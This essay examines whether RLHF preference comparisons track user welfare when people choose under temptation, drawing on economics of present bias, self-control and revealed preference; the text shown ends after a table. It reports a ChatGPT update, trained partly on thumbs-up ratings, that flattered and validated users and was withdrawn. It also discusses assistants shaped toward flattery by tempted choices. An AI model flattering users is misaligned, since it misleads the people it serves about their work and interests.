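# Whether human preference comparisons reflect welfare when people choose under temptation

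## How comparisons train an assistant, and how temptation changes a choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on human judgments. A person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to train a second model that predicts which response people would choose, then adjust the assistant until its responses score well on that prediction. The method suits requests without a checkable right answer, because most people can pick the better of two responses even when nobody can write a formula for a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal.

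Economists call the ordering they infer from a person's choices *revealed preference*, and they have long disputed how much they can learn from it about what is good for that person. For example, people smoke after swearing off cigarettes, or watch another episode at one in the morning. RLHF raises the same problem because developers use it to tune an assistant to people's picks, which may not reflect welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) when the person chooses under temptation.

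### From a pick to a score

Training starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good responses, which teaches it to answer requests. Then they collect preference comparisons, in which the model produces two responses to a prompt and a person judges which is better. On many labelling forms, the person also rates how much better it is, on a five- or eight-point scale. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, almost everyone discards this rating before training and keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The chosen response can itself be wrong, if the rejected one was worse.

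To turn picks into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response gets a number r, and the probability that a judge picks response A over response B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the scores have no zero point. They rank responses against each other, and a high score is not evidence that a response helped anyone. Lambert derives the formula in *Lecture 2* and calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

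The model that supplies the numbers is the reward model. It is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number for a whole response. For every comparison in the data, training reduces the quantity

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is large when the reward model has the two responses in the wrong order and close to zero when the chosen one leads by a wide margin. Suppose a hundred judges see the same pair and 65 pick A. The total is then lowest when A leads by log(65/35), or about 0.62. So the reward model converts a share of votes into a margin, and it arrives at the same margin whether the 65 voted out of considered judgment or because A was the easy option.

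In the last stage the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers maximise

average r(x, y) − λ × KL(assistant, starting model)

where x is the prompt and y the response. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's responses have moved from those of the model that entered this stage, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the assistant near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. Note that nothing in this objective asks the assistant to reproduce the judges' split of 65 to 35. Training pushes it towards the response that won.

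Training an assistant on human comparisons assumes that a higher score means a better assistant. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list this among the assumptions the method inherits from earlier fields, where an engineer could say exactly what success was. The usual mathematical justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that one number per outcome can represent a person's preferences if they are complete, consistent and meet two further conditions. Lambert thinks that people who compare responses satisfy essentially none of the conditions. Their preferences drift while they label, shift with the framing, and can be circular on complex questions. Temptation is one case of this instability, but it is more predictable than most because economists can say in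 which direction it moves a choice.

### Whose picks, and how many of them are human

Professional raters produce the comparison datasets behind the best-known assistants. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a laboratory buying these comparisons hires a vendor, agrees on a long document of instructions and corner cases, and receives the data in weekly batches. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for perhaps six weeks. A paid rater therefore applies the buyer's standard as well as their own taste, and often has no use for the answer. Sometimes the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Lambert lists whether to separate the two jobs as an open question, since a rater who judges replies to their own words may reward an assistant for agreeing with them.

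User feedback comes from people while they use the product. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two responses shown side by side. They have a use for the answer and no instructions for judging it. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a ChatGPT update added thumbs data as a further reward signal. The company withdrew that update because it flattered and validated users too readily.

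A third source is engagement, meaning how much, how long or how often people use a product, when a company treats that as a sign of what they want. Unlike the other two, it doesn't require anyone to judge anything. According to OpenAI, it ran A/B tests that gave a small share of users a candidate model before the rest, and looked at their usage patterns alongside thumbs ratings and side-by-side picks. Usage helped the company decide whether to release a model. This is separate from training, but it still affects which assistant people end up with.

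It is harder to say how much of this process survives in current training. In 2025 and 2026 developers generate much of their data with other models, partly because it costs less, and they can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, estimates that a single human preference judgment costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. The best-known way of using AI judgments is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles. A model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it, and developers fine-tune on the revisions. Then a model reads a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and picks the response that fits them better. Developers train a reward model on these picks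 as they would on human ones.

Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026 and reports that Claude uses it to construct several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI says its reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification, and whether users like it. In a related technique, the judging model uses a rubric, a checklist that it or another model has written for the particular prompt.

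Assistants are still trained partly on human comparisons. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference data perform about as well, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI-generated data in the latest models is not public, so outsiders do not know how much of an assistant's training a flaw in human choices would affect.

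Lambert also gives the rule of thumb that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. Temptation fits this rule badly because it pulls most people's choices in the same direction, and collecting more comparisons doesn't average that out as it does noise. Lambert himself treats the taste for flattery as a bias that comes from people and that labelling instructions often fail to cover.

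### What welfare might consist in

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three kinds, a division familiar from Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s. According to the first, a life goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied. According to the second, how well it goes depends on felt experience, such as enjoyment, relief, boredom and pain. According to the third, certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

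A student with homework due tonight can ask an assistant either to solve a problem for her or to teach her how to solve it. If welfare is felt experience, the solution has the advantage of sparing her an unpleasant hour, though a miserable exam next week would count against it. The lesson leaves her with some understanding, which is good in itself on an objective-goods account. If welfare is getting what she prefers, the answer depends on which preference counts, because what she wants tonight may differ from what she wanted on Sunday when she planned her week.

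RLHF starts from a choice and measures none of these three things directly. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert points to two economists who thought choices alone were not enough to infer preferences. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choosing something is different from preferring it. Albert Hirschman added in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. The student may wish she wanted the lesson, but she cannot record that wish on a form with two buttons.

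### Present bias, with numbers

Temptation is attraction to an option that a person would reject if choosing in advance or on reflection. Economists' most common model of it is present bias, extra weight on immediate costs and benefits. The standard formula, which David Laibson brought into wide use in the 1990s, values a stream of benefits u(0) now, u(1) next period, u(2) after that, and so on, as

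U = u(0) + β × [δ u(1) + δ² u(2) + δ³ u(3) + …]

Here δ (delta) is ordinary impatience, which discounts each further period by the same proportion. β (beta) is present bias, which discounts everything that is not immediate by the same additional factor, regardless of delay. A person whose β is 1 sticks to plans unless something changes, however impatient they are, but plans can reverse when β is below 1. Someone comparing next week with the week after applies β to both, so it cancels. Once next week arrives, β applies only to the later option.

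The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. "Solve it for me" gives the student immediate relief worth 10. "Teach me" gives her immediate relief worth 4, since the homework still gets done but with more effort, and a benefit worth 9 a week later. Her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. The resulting values are used as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, so she picks the higher-valued option more often but not every time.

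| When she compares them | "Solve it for me" | "Teach me" | Comparisons that favour solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the homework due | 10 | 4 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 | about 65% |
| A week ahead | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × (4 + 9) = 7.8 | about 14% |

Solving leads by 0.6 when she chooses in the moment, but teaching leads by 1.8 when she chooses a week ahead. The only difference between the two rows is how far away the homework is; her information and tastes are the same. Her *long-run preference*, what she prefers when no option is immediate, is for teaching.

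Reward models fitted separately to the two rows would rank solving and teaching in opposite orders, even though the same person made both sets of choices. Reinforcement learning on the first model would push the assistant towards handing over solutions, and on the second towards teaching. Each model would predict the picks in its own data as well as any model could, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to trust one over the other. If the two sets of comparisons are pooled in equal parts, solving wins about 39% of the time, so the pooled model favours teaching. A pool with enough in-the-moment picks would favour solving instead, so the ranking would depend on when the developers happened to ask.

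Laboratory tests for present bias apply the same logic to money. An experimenter finds the sum x today that a subject values as much as y in a month, and the sum z in a month that the subject values as much as w in two months. If value rises in proportion to money, the formula implies that x/y equals βδ and z/w equals δ, so an x/y smaller than z/w suggests that β is below 1. Dean (2022) notes in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of graduate lecture slides, that a subject can also produce this pattern if they doubt that the experimenter will pay in a month or are short of cash this week.

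Behaviour at work is in some ways better evidence. Dean describes a study by Kaur and colleagues of 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India, who earned piece rates and collected their pay at the end of the week. Over eight months, they typed more as payday approached, and Dean considers the effect's size inconsistent with ordinary discounting. But output rose gradually through the week, and he asks whether that fits the beta-delta formula, which with δ near 1 predicts little change until the reward becomes immediate, then a jump. The formula captures the reversal of plans well enough for the student's case, but it is less certain how steeply the pull of a reward grows as it gets closer.

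### Habit, costly resistance and mistaken belief

A student with no present bias might still click "solve it for me" because she has clicked it all term. A habit is a response to a cue, built up by repetition, and it can bypass any weighing of pros and cons. Asking her a week ahead removes the cue if it is the approaching deadline, but if the cue is the two familiar buttons, she may click the same one in any week.

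Temptation can also do harm when she resists it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer modelled this case by looking at how people choose between menus before choosing anything from them. Suppose the lesson is worth 13 to her in the long run and the solution 10, as in the example without β, and the solution also exerts a pull worth 2. She picks the lesson, because 13 beats 10 + 2, but resisting the solution lowers her welfare by 2, so she ends up with 11. An assistant that offered only the lesson would have left her with 13. If the pull is 5 instead, she gives in, since 15 beats 13, and ends up with 10. In the first case, the comparison correctly ranks the lesson above the solution but gives the reward model no sign of her loss from resisting. That loss would show only in a *commitment choice*, one that removes or restricts a person's own later options, such as choosing beforehand not to be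 offered the solution.

Toussaert looked for such people in a laboratory experiment that Dean reports. Subjects watched a changing four-digit number for up to an hour and earned $2 each time they reported it correctly when prompted. The temptation was to read another participant's account of an incredible life event, which meant giving up payment for one of the five prompts. Before the task, subjects ranked three menus: no story, the story for certain, and a free choice between them. Of 120 subjects, 43 (36%) ranked "no story" first, the free choice second and the story last, compared with about 8% if people had ranked at random. These 43 wanted the option removed, yet only one of them guessed that a person with the same ranking would give in and read. When Toussaert also took into account what subjects would pay to exchange one menu for another, the group shrank to 28, or 23%. They are a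 minority, in a setting designed to produce curiosity, but they are enough to show that people can choose well and still be troubled by the temptation.

*Short-term pull* is the part of an option's attraction that comes from temptation, habit or present bias. It does not include mistaken belief. Suppose a student has a β of 1 but wrongly believes that the lesson will bring her 4 next week, when it would bring 9. She compares 10 with 8 and picks the solution in about 88% of comparisons, whether she chooses tonight or a week ahead. Choosing in advance would not correct her error, but seeing her likely exam results might. Advance choice can change what the student with present bias picks, but telling her that the lesson is worth 9 does not, because she already knows.

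Many real picks will have both causes. A user who gives a thumbs-up to flattering advice may enjoy the flattery and also believe the advice is sound, and the thumbs-up looks the same whichever reason led to it.

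## The view that choice is the best evidence of welfare

Suppose a user who is writing a novel can show each chapter to an assistant that criticises it candidly or to one that praises everything. She has no false beliefs about flattery and knows she can learn nothing about the chapter from the praise, but most evenings she picks the flattering assistant. Many people would say that she is letting herself down, but economists who treat choice as the best evidence of welfare would ask how those people could know that.

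The writer knows things that no observer does: how tired she is, how badly the last round of criticism stung, and whether she wants to publish the novel or writes it for fun. A rater or a developer has only a chapter and two replies to go on. She would choose differently on a calm Sunday, but she may judge the value of comfort better when she needs it. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) doesn't endorse this view, but it takes seriously the possibility that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance.

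Anyone who overrules her also needs a standard of welfare that doesn't come from her choices, and she can dispute whatever they propose. If the standard is happiness, someone has to decide whether to measure it while she reads the praise or when she finishes the novel. If it is a list of worthwhile goods, she may not accept the list. Bernheim considers both inferring well-being from behaviour and measuring it directly, and finds serious conceptual difficulties in each. Both sides can at least observe what she chooses.

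### Revealed preference without psychology

Paul Samuelson laid the basis for revealed preference theory in 1938. The theory requires consistency, so a person who has picked x over y should not pick y on another occasion when x is available. If her choices meet this condition across enough sets of options, an economist can describe them as if she had a single ranking and always took the highest-ranked option available. This description is not a claim about what goes on in her head.

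In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a strict version of this approach against neuroeconomists, who study decisions with evidence from the brain. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economic data can at best reveal what a person wants or has chosen in a particular situation, and that standard economics has no way of using other kinds of evidence to adjust that person's preferences. According to Noahpinion (2015), the economist Noah Smith's blog, they accept psychology as a source of ideas for models but object to using it to test those models or to build new welfare criteria such as happiness.

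*The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides for a talk Gul prepared with Pesendorfer, describes the economist's notion of welfare as a definition rather than a theory. On this view, evidence can't disprove the notion, so a critic can only offer a different definition. Bryan Caplan, in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, grants that a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers, but he thinks Gul and Pesendorfer take this kind of reasoning too far.

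If "welfare" is defined as whatever the novelist chooses, then her pick reflects her welfare whatever happens to her or the novel. That can't be refuted, but it also can't help a developer find out whether the assistant is doing her any good. The claim that choice is the best *evidence* of welfare is more useful because it could turn out to be false. Neither version settles what the developer should do when the novelist's choices conflict.

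### What a choice of menu adds

Gul and Pesendorfer had a way of handling such conflicts that uses nothing except choices. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning, but expects to crave a hamburger by noon, may book a vegetarian restaurant. An economist can observe that choice of menu as easily as her choice of a dish. The lesson and the solution in the student's case were a simple example of their formula, which values a menu A as

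U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is the *commitment ranking*, which is how she ranks options when each would be the only one on the menu. The *temptation ranking*, v, measures how strongly each option tempts her. The first term picks out the option she will take. The second subtracts the v of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she takes it. The difference in v between that option and the one she takes is her *cost of self-control*. If she takes the most tempting option, the difference is zero and the menu is worth only the u of that option.

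The formula can distinguish three cases, illustrated here by novelists with invented numbers. Ruth resists the flattering assistant, and Nadia gives in to it. Joan simply likes it and would choose it on a Sunday too, perhaps because she writes for fun and praise is part of that.

| | Ruth | Nadia | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| u: candid, flattering | 10, 6 | 10, 6 | 10, 13 |
| v: candid, flattering | 1, 4 | 1, 8 | 1, 1 |
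| u + v: candid, flattering | 11, 10 | 11, 14 | 11, 14 |
| Pick when both are available | candid | flattering | flattering |
| Value of having only the candid assistant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of having both | 11 − 4 = 7 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| Value of having only the flattering assistant | 6 | 6 | 13 |

Ruth loses 3 by resisting the flattering assistant, so she would prefer it to be unavailable, although she never uses it. Nadia would gain 4 if it disappeared, and Joan would lose 3. Yet Nadia and Joan make the same choice and have the same values of u + v. If those values were used as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, both women would favour flattery in about 95% of comparisons, and a reward model would learn the same margin from both.

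Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, under their assumptions, the choice from a menu maximises u + v. (Someone completely overwhelmed by temptation maximises v, and u only breaks ties.) An observer who sees only those choices can't recover u, because moving any amount of an option's value from u to v leaves every choice unchanged. The observer can recover u from choices between menus. For example, Nadia would choose the candid assistant alone over having both, and Joan would refuse the same offer. For people who sometimes resist temptation, menu choices also reveal v. If the flattering assistant's pull on Ruth fell from 4 to 3, she would still pick the candid one, but having both would be worth 8 to her instead of 7.

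Anyone who defends preference comparisons by appeal to revealed preference faces a problem when people choose under temptation. In a comparison, a person chooses from a two-item menu that someone else has set. In the model of temptation built by two of revealed preference's strictest defenders, that choice doesn't reveal what the person would commit to. Defenders can still say that choice is the best evidence of welfare as long as they include commitment choices, but comparison data contain none.

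The model also relies on a questionable assumption, which Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she must like the two menus combined no more than A and no less than B. This makes sense if temptation depends only on the most tempting option on a menu. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that the assumption can fail when temptations add up or occur at random, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that it rules out plausible forms of temptation. An app with ten flattering personalities may well be harder to resist than one with only the most flattering of the ten. Nadia's choice of menu would still show that she wants to be rid of them, but this formula could misstate how much worse off they make her.

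### A rule that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel have a more basic doubt. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) argues that economists can't settle a conflict between choices by constructing preferences that rationalise them. The later paper applies similar reasoning to choices about choices. Nadia decides on Sunday to remove the flattering assistant, when she is at a distance from the temptation, so her decision can't show that a distance is the right place to judge from. Asking her to choose between her Sunday choice and her evening one raises the same question, because she would make that choice at a distance too.

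Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule that leaves two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict. Option x is better for her than option y if she never picks y when x is available, across all the choice situations that count. A choice situation consists of a set of options and an *ancillary condition*, which is a circumstance, such as the hour, the order of the options or the default, that may change her pick but that the person evaluating her welfare treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the resulting ranking has no cycles. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice leaves unranked every pair that theirs does.

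By this rule, the flattering assistant is better for Joan, who picks it every time. For Nadia, who picks the candid one on Sunday and the flattering one in the evening, neither is better. The student with homework is in Nadia's position. Solving was worth 10 to her at once, teaching was worth 4 at once and 9 later, and her β was 0.6. To see how the result depends on teaching's later benefit, we can replace the 9 with b and ignore the randomness in her picks. On the night itself, she chooses teaching only if 4 + 0.6b exceeds 10, so b must be above 10. A week ahead, she chooses it if 4 + b exceeds 10, so b need only be above 6. By the rule, then, teaching is better when b is above 10 and solving is better when b is below 6. Between 6 and 10, where her 9 falls, neither is better.

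The gap widens when benefits are further away, because the rule also covers decisions made in many small steps, with a chance to give in to temptation at each one. Bernheim and Rangel consider an example with daily periods and a β of 0.95. Even without ordinary impatience, an option then counts as better only if it still wins after its benefits lose 5% of their weight for each day of delay. A benefit thirty days away keeps about 21% of its weight. They concede that the rule may then help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving. A novelist's improvement over a year of honest criticism is much closer to retirement saving.

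The rule is also hard to apply to comparison data, because a single contrary choice leaves a pair unranked. Under the Bradley-Terry formula every response wins some of the time, so a developer who applied the rule strictly would rank almost nothing. Reward-model training is closer to what Bernheim and Rangel call a preponderance criterion, which follows a person's usual choice and disregards the exceptions. They see two problems with it. First, the result depends on which choices are counted. Someone with present bias would choose the patient option on most dates, but she may face the actual decision mostly when the temptation is in front of her. Second, she may decide best in a situation that rarely occurs.

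### Leaving out suspect choices

To get more answers from the rule, Bernheim and Rangel exclude choices made when the person misunderstood what was on offer, for example because her attention or memory failed or she forecast the consequences wrongly. In one of their examples, a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, they would go by his choice of x. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience can disqualify a choice in this way, but the ranking still comes only from the choices that remain.

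This rule deals well with mistaken belief. A user who takes the flattering assistant's praise for an honest assessment doesn't know what she is choosing, so an analyst can set that choice aside and use the ones she makes after finding out how the assistant works. But Nadia already knows what she is choosing, and temptation is not in itself a misunderstanding, so on a plain reading of the rule her evening choices still count as evidence of her welfare.

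But the boundary between choices that count as evidence of welfare and choices that don't can move. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues associated with the drug. Choices made near those cues therefore rest on badly processed information, and Bernheim and Rangel would rely on other choices instead, such as advance commitments. Somebody could describe a chat window at eleven at night in the same terms, and then Nadia's evening choices would be excluded too. The obvious objection is that anyone who does this is deciding which of her choices to trust while claiming only to correct an error. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* extends the objection to any attempt to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without error.

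Bernheim and Rangel answer that their method makes the judgment explicit. Where hard evidence is missing, they would provisionally mark a situation as suspect if reasonable people tend to agree that it leads to poor decisions. Anyone who disagrees can put the situation back and see which conclusions change. This is a gain because it makes the judgment much easier to dispute, but someone still has to make it. Nobody would object to the judgment in the blind man's case, but Nadia might object in hers.

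Deciding what counts as an ancillary condition takes a similar judgment. Bernheim and Rangel treat the time of choice as one, but they treat hunger as a fact about the person that affects what an option is worth to her. If Nadia's loneliness in the evening is like hunger, then praise on a lonely evening is a different good from praise on a Sunday, and her choices don't conflict. The chooser's better knowledge of her own situation matters most here, since she is best placed to say whether her loneliness is like hunger or is an ancillary condition.

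### Opportunity in place of satisfied preference

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Robert Sugden gives up looking for the preferences behind people's choices. He regards the failures of rational choice theory as systemic rather than isolated anomalies, and suspects that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences. If so, Nadia may have no settled preference to discover. Sugden still wants to defend consumers' freedom to choose, so he needs a reason that doesn't depend on their getting what they prefer.

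Sugden's reason is that opportunity is valuable to the person who has it. In a review of Sugden's *The Community of Advantage*, Richard Godden explains that each person considers herself better off with more opportunity than with less, and that this standard treats people as responsible agents. Sugden's *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) applies the idea to a model economy in which rational traders compete to profit from consumers who are not rational. In equilibrium the economy meets his criterion, even though the consumers' choices may not fit any consistent ranking.

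A follower of Sugden would want the novelist to have both assistants and would not ask whether she picked well. An assistant trained on pooled comparisons is much the same for everyone who uses it. By Sugden's standard, it matters less whether Nadia's or Joan's picks trained the assistant than whether each of them can easily get a different one. His position therefore supports giving users a choice among assistants, but it gives little support to the claim that comparisons track welfare.

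Nadia is a hard case for Sugden's criterion, because she would choose to have fewer options. One answer is that a switch for turning off flattery adds to her opportunities on Sunday. But using it removes an opportunity on Monday evening, and the principle that more is better doesn't settle which matters more. *Taking psychology seriously* criticises Sugden using self-determination theory, a psychological account of what people need to act autonomously. The paper calls his criterion a step in the right direction that draws too little on psychology. Nadia can have every option open and still feel, each evening, that the choice was not really hers.

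### The charge of paternalism

A developer might train its assistant to be candid even though users' comparisons favour flattery. Because the developer can't tell Nadia from Joan, Joan would lose flattery that she wanted, knew about and would have chosen on any day. The charge of paternalism is that the developer has replaced her idea of a good life with its own, without any special knowledge of her to justify doing so. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar charge against their own field. They say that economists who separate the utility that drives choices from "true" utility must either make paternalistic judgments or find some other measure of well-being.

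The best reply relies on the user's own choices. If Nadia turned flattery off on Sunday, an assistant that stays candid on Monday evening is applying a standard that she set. A developer who follows her evening clicks is also taking a side, because that overrules her Sunday choice. As long as everyone gets the same assistant, someone will be worse off than they would be with the other kind. With the invented numbers, a flattering assistant lowers Nadia's welfare by 4 compared with a candid one, and a candid assistant lowers Joan's by 3 compared with a flattering one.

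This reply works only where a user's choices conflict and the developer has evidence that they do. It gives no reason to overrule Joan. It is also weak when a developer has never seen a Sunday choice and assumes that users would be grateful on reflection, which is a guess and may be a convenient one. Bernheim and Rangel do accept paternalism for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as young children and people with dementia. Even then, they suggest working from the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. That exception clearly does not cover a novelist who knows exactly what she is picking.

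## The view that the long-run self sets the standard

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't determine which assistant is better for Nadia, because she picks the candid one on Sunday and the flattering one on Monday evening. Other economists and computer scientists would go by her Sunday choice. They think a choice made under temptation doesn't accurately reflect a person's own preferences, and that her long-run preference is the right measure of her welfare. They also think this leaves them less open to the charge of paternalism, because she holds that standard herself.

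In the present-bias formula, the view amounts to setting β to 1. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, who did much to develop the theory of present bias in the late 1990s, assess welfare this way. They treat β as affecting what a person chooses but not how good it is for her. For the student with homework, teaching is then better than solving by 13 to 10, whereas Bernheim and Rangel's rule left the two unranked.

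A developer who accepted this view would want comparisons that people make in advance. In the student's case, these would rank the options correctly but understate the margin, because β still shrinks the value of both options when she chooses a week ahead. She would favour teaching in about 86% of comparisons, whereas teaching's full lead of 3 would give 95%.

Experiments can show whether people shift towards the tempting option as it gets closer. Whether the earlier choice should then take priority is a separate question, and harder to settle.

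### Snacks chosen a week ahead and on the day

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam who did not know they were in an experiment. Each employee chose a snack to receive a week later, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a Mars bar or crisps. When the experimenters returned, they denied knowing what anyone had chosen and told everyone to take whatever they liked. Each visit took place either just after lunch, when people were full, or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, which produced four groups of 50.

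| Appetite when choosing ahead, then on the day | Chose fruit a week ahead | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the rest, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| Full, hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry, full | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| Full, full | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Overall, about half of the employees chose fruit for the following week, but only about one in six took it on the day. Nearly all the switches were away from fruit, whereas noise would have produced switches in both directions.

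Someone who chose fruit after lunch might have switched without being tempted, because she hadn't foreseen how hungry she would be at five o'clock. But this can't explain the last row, because those employees were full on both occasions and could predict their appetite from how they felt. Most of those who had chosen fruit still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the desire is, but ask their future selves for restraint they won't show now.

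The first two rows do contain a mistaken belief. Both groups chose for an afternoon when they would be hungry, but people who had just eaten were twice as likely to pick fruit as people who were hungry when they chose. This complicates using advance choice as the standard, because the advance choice also depends on a passing state. A person who has just had lunch may be calm, but she is not well placed to judge what she will want when she is hungry.

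The employees may also have picked fruit a week ahead partly to look sensible in front of a stranger, when doing so required no sacrifice yet. Read and van Leeuwen did not let anyone make the first choice binding, so we can't tell how many of those who switched from fruit would have wanted to be held to their first choice.

### Time limits on social media

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, let people commit to limits on their own screen time. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly selected group could set daily time limits for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so setting one was a commitment, and participants were not paid to do it. Even so, 78% of the group set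 limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the last weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep this access for three weeks.

The experiment also tested for habit, and found that using the apps less weakened the desire to use them. Another randomly selected group received $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

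To combine the two results, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which a person chooses as if each unit of use were worth γ (gamma) more than she would have judged in advance. Use also builds up a stock of habit, which raises the appeal of later use:

s(next period) = ρ × [s(now) + x(now)]

Here x is use, s is the stock of habit and ρ (rho), which lies between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. Without temptation (γ = 0), participants would have used the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a reduction of 31%. Based on the limits, temptation directly accounts for an estimated 22 of those minutes. Habit accounts for the rest, because overuse in one period makes use more appealing in the next.

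The 22-minute figure is an experimental result, while the 48-minute figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed temptation completely, and if they removed only part of it, the true share would be higher. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match the screen time they called ideal, and the researchers expect that offering limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers in the first months of a pandemic, although reweighting them to resemble the American population raises the estimate.

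Mistaken beliefs contributed less to overuse than temptation did. Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They mostly knew how much they would use the apps, so better forecasts alone would not have removed the overuse.

But people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The limits produced no statistically clear improvement in overall well-being, and the payments produced a small one, mostly through better concentration. Neither had a significant effect on happiness or life satisfaction. These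 were effects over a few weeks, but they suggest that someone can get closer to her long-run preference without feeling much better.

### The host who refills the bowl

A company that took all of this use as a sign of what people want would be wrong about nearly a third of it, by the standard people set in advance. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why a well-meaning company could still make this mistake. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, who only wants to please her, concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl. She may love them, or she may be hoping he will move the bowl away, even as she reaches for another chip. He can't tell which from how much she eats, though refilling the bowl would probably have been right if it had held salad.

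In their model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. Each item has a value u to "system 1", the impulsive side of her, and a value v to "system 2", the side that thinks ahead. (The names are only labels, and the model doesn't depend on any theory of how the brain works.) If u is above zero, she goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise she stops to think, and system 2 decides. Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

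- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call it *moreishness*.
- q, the *span*, is the probability after each item that she still has a use for more.
- v, from here on, is the average value of an item to system 2 while that use lasts.
- W is what she could have got from the same time elsewhere, per item.

A visit has two parts. In the first, she still has a use for the content. Since this ends after each item with probability 1 − q, it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings her a net gain of v − W. In the second part she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This takes a further p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together:

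expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second quantity is negative, a user who foresees it doesn't visit at all, and both become zero.

Suppose q is 0.8, v is 2 and W is 1. The first part of the visit then lasts 5 items on average and is worth 5 to her. The table shows what happens when the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

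| p | Session length if she visits | Net utility if she visits | Does she visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | yes |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 | just about |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | no |

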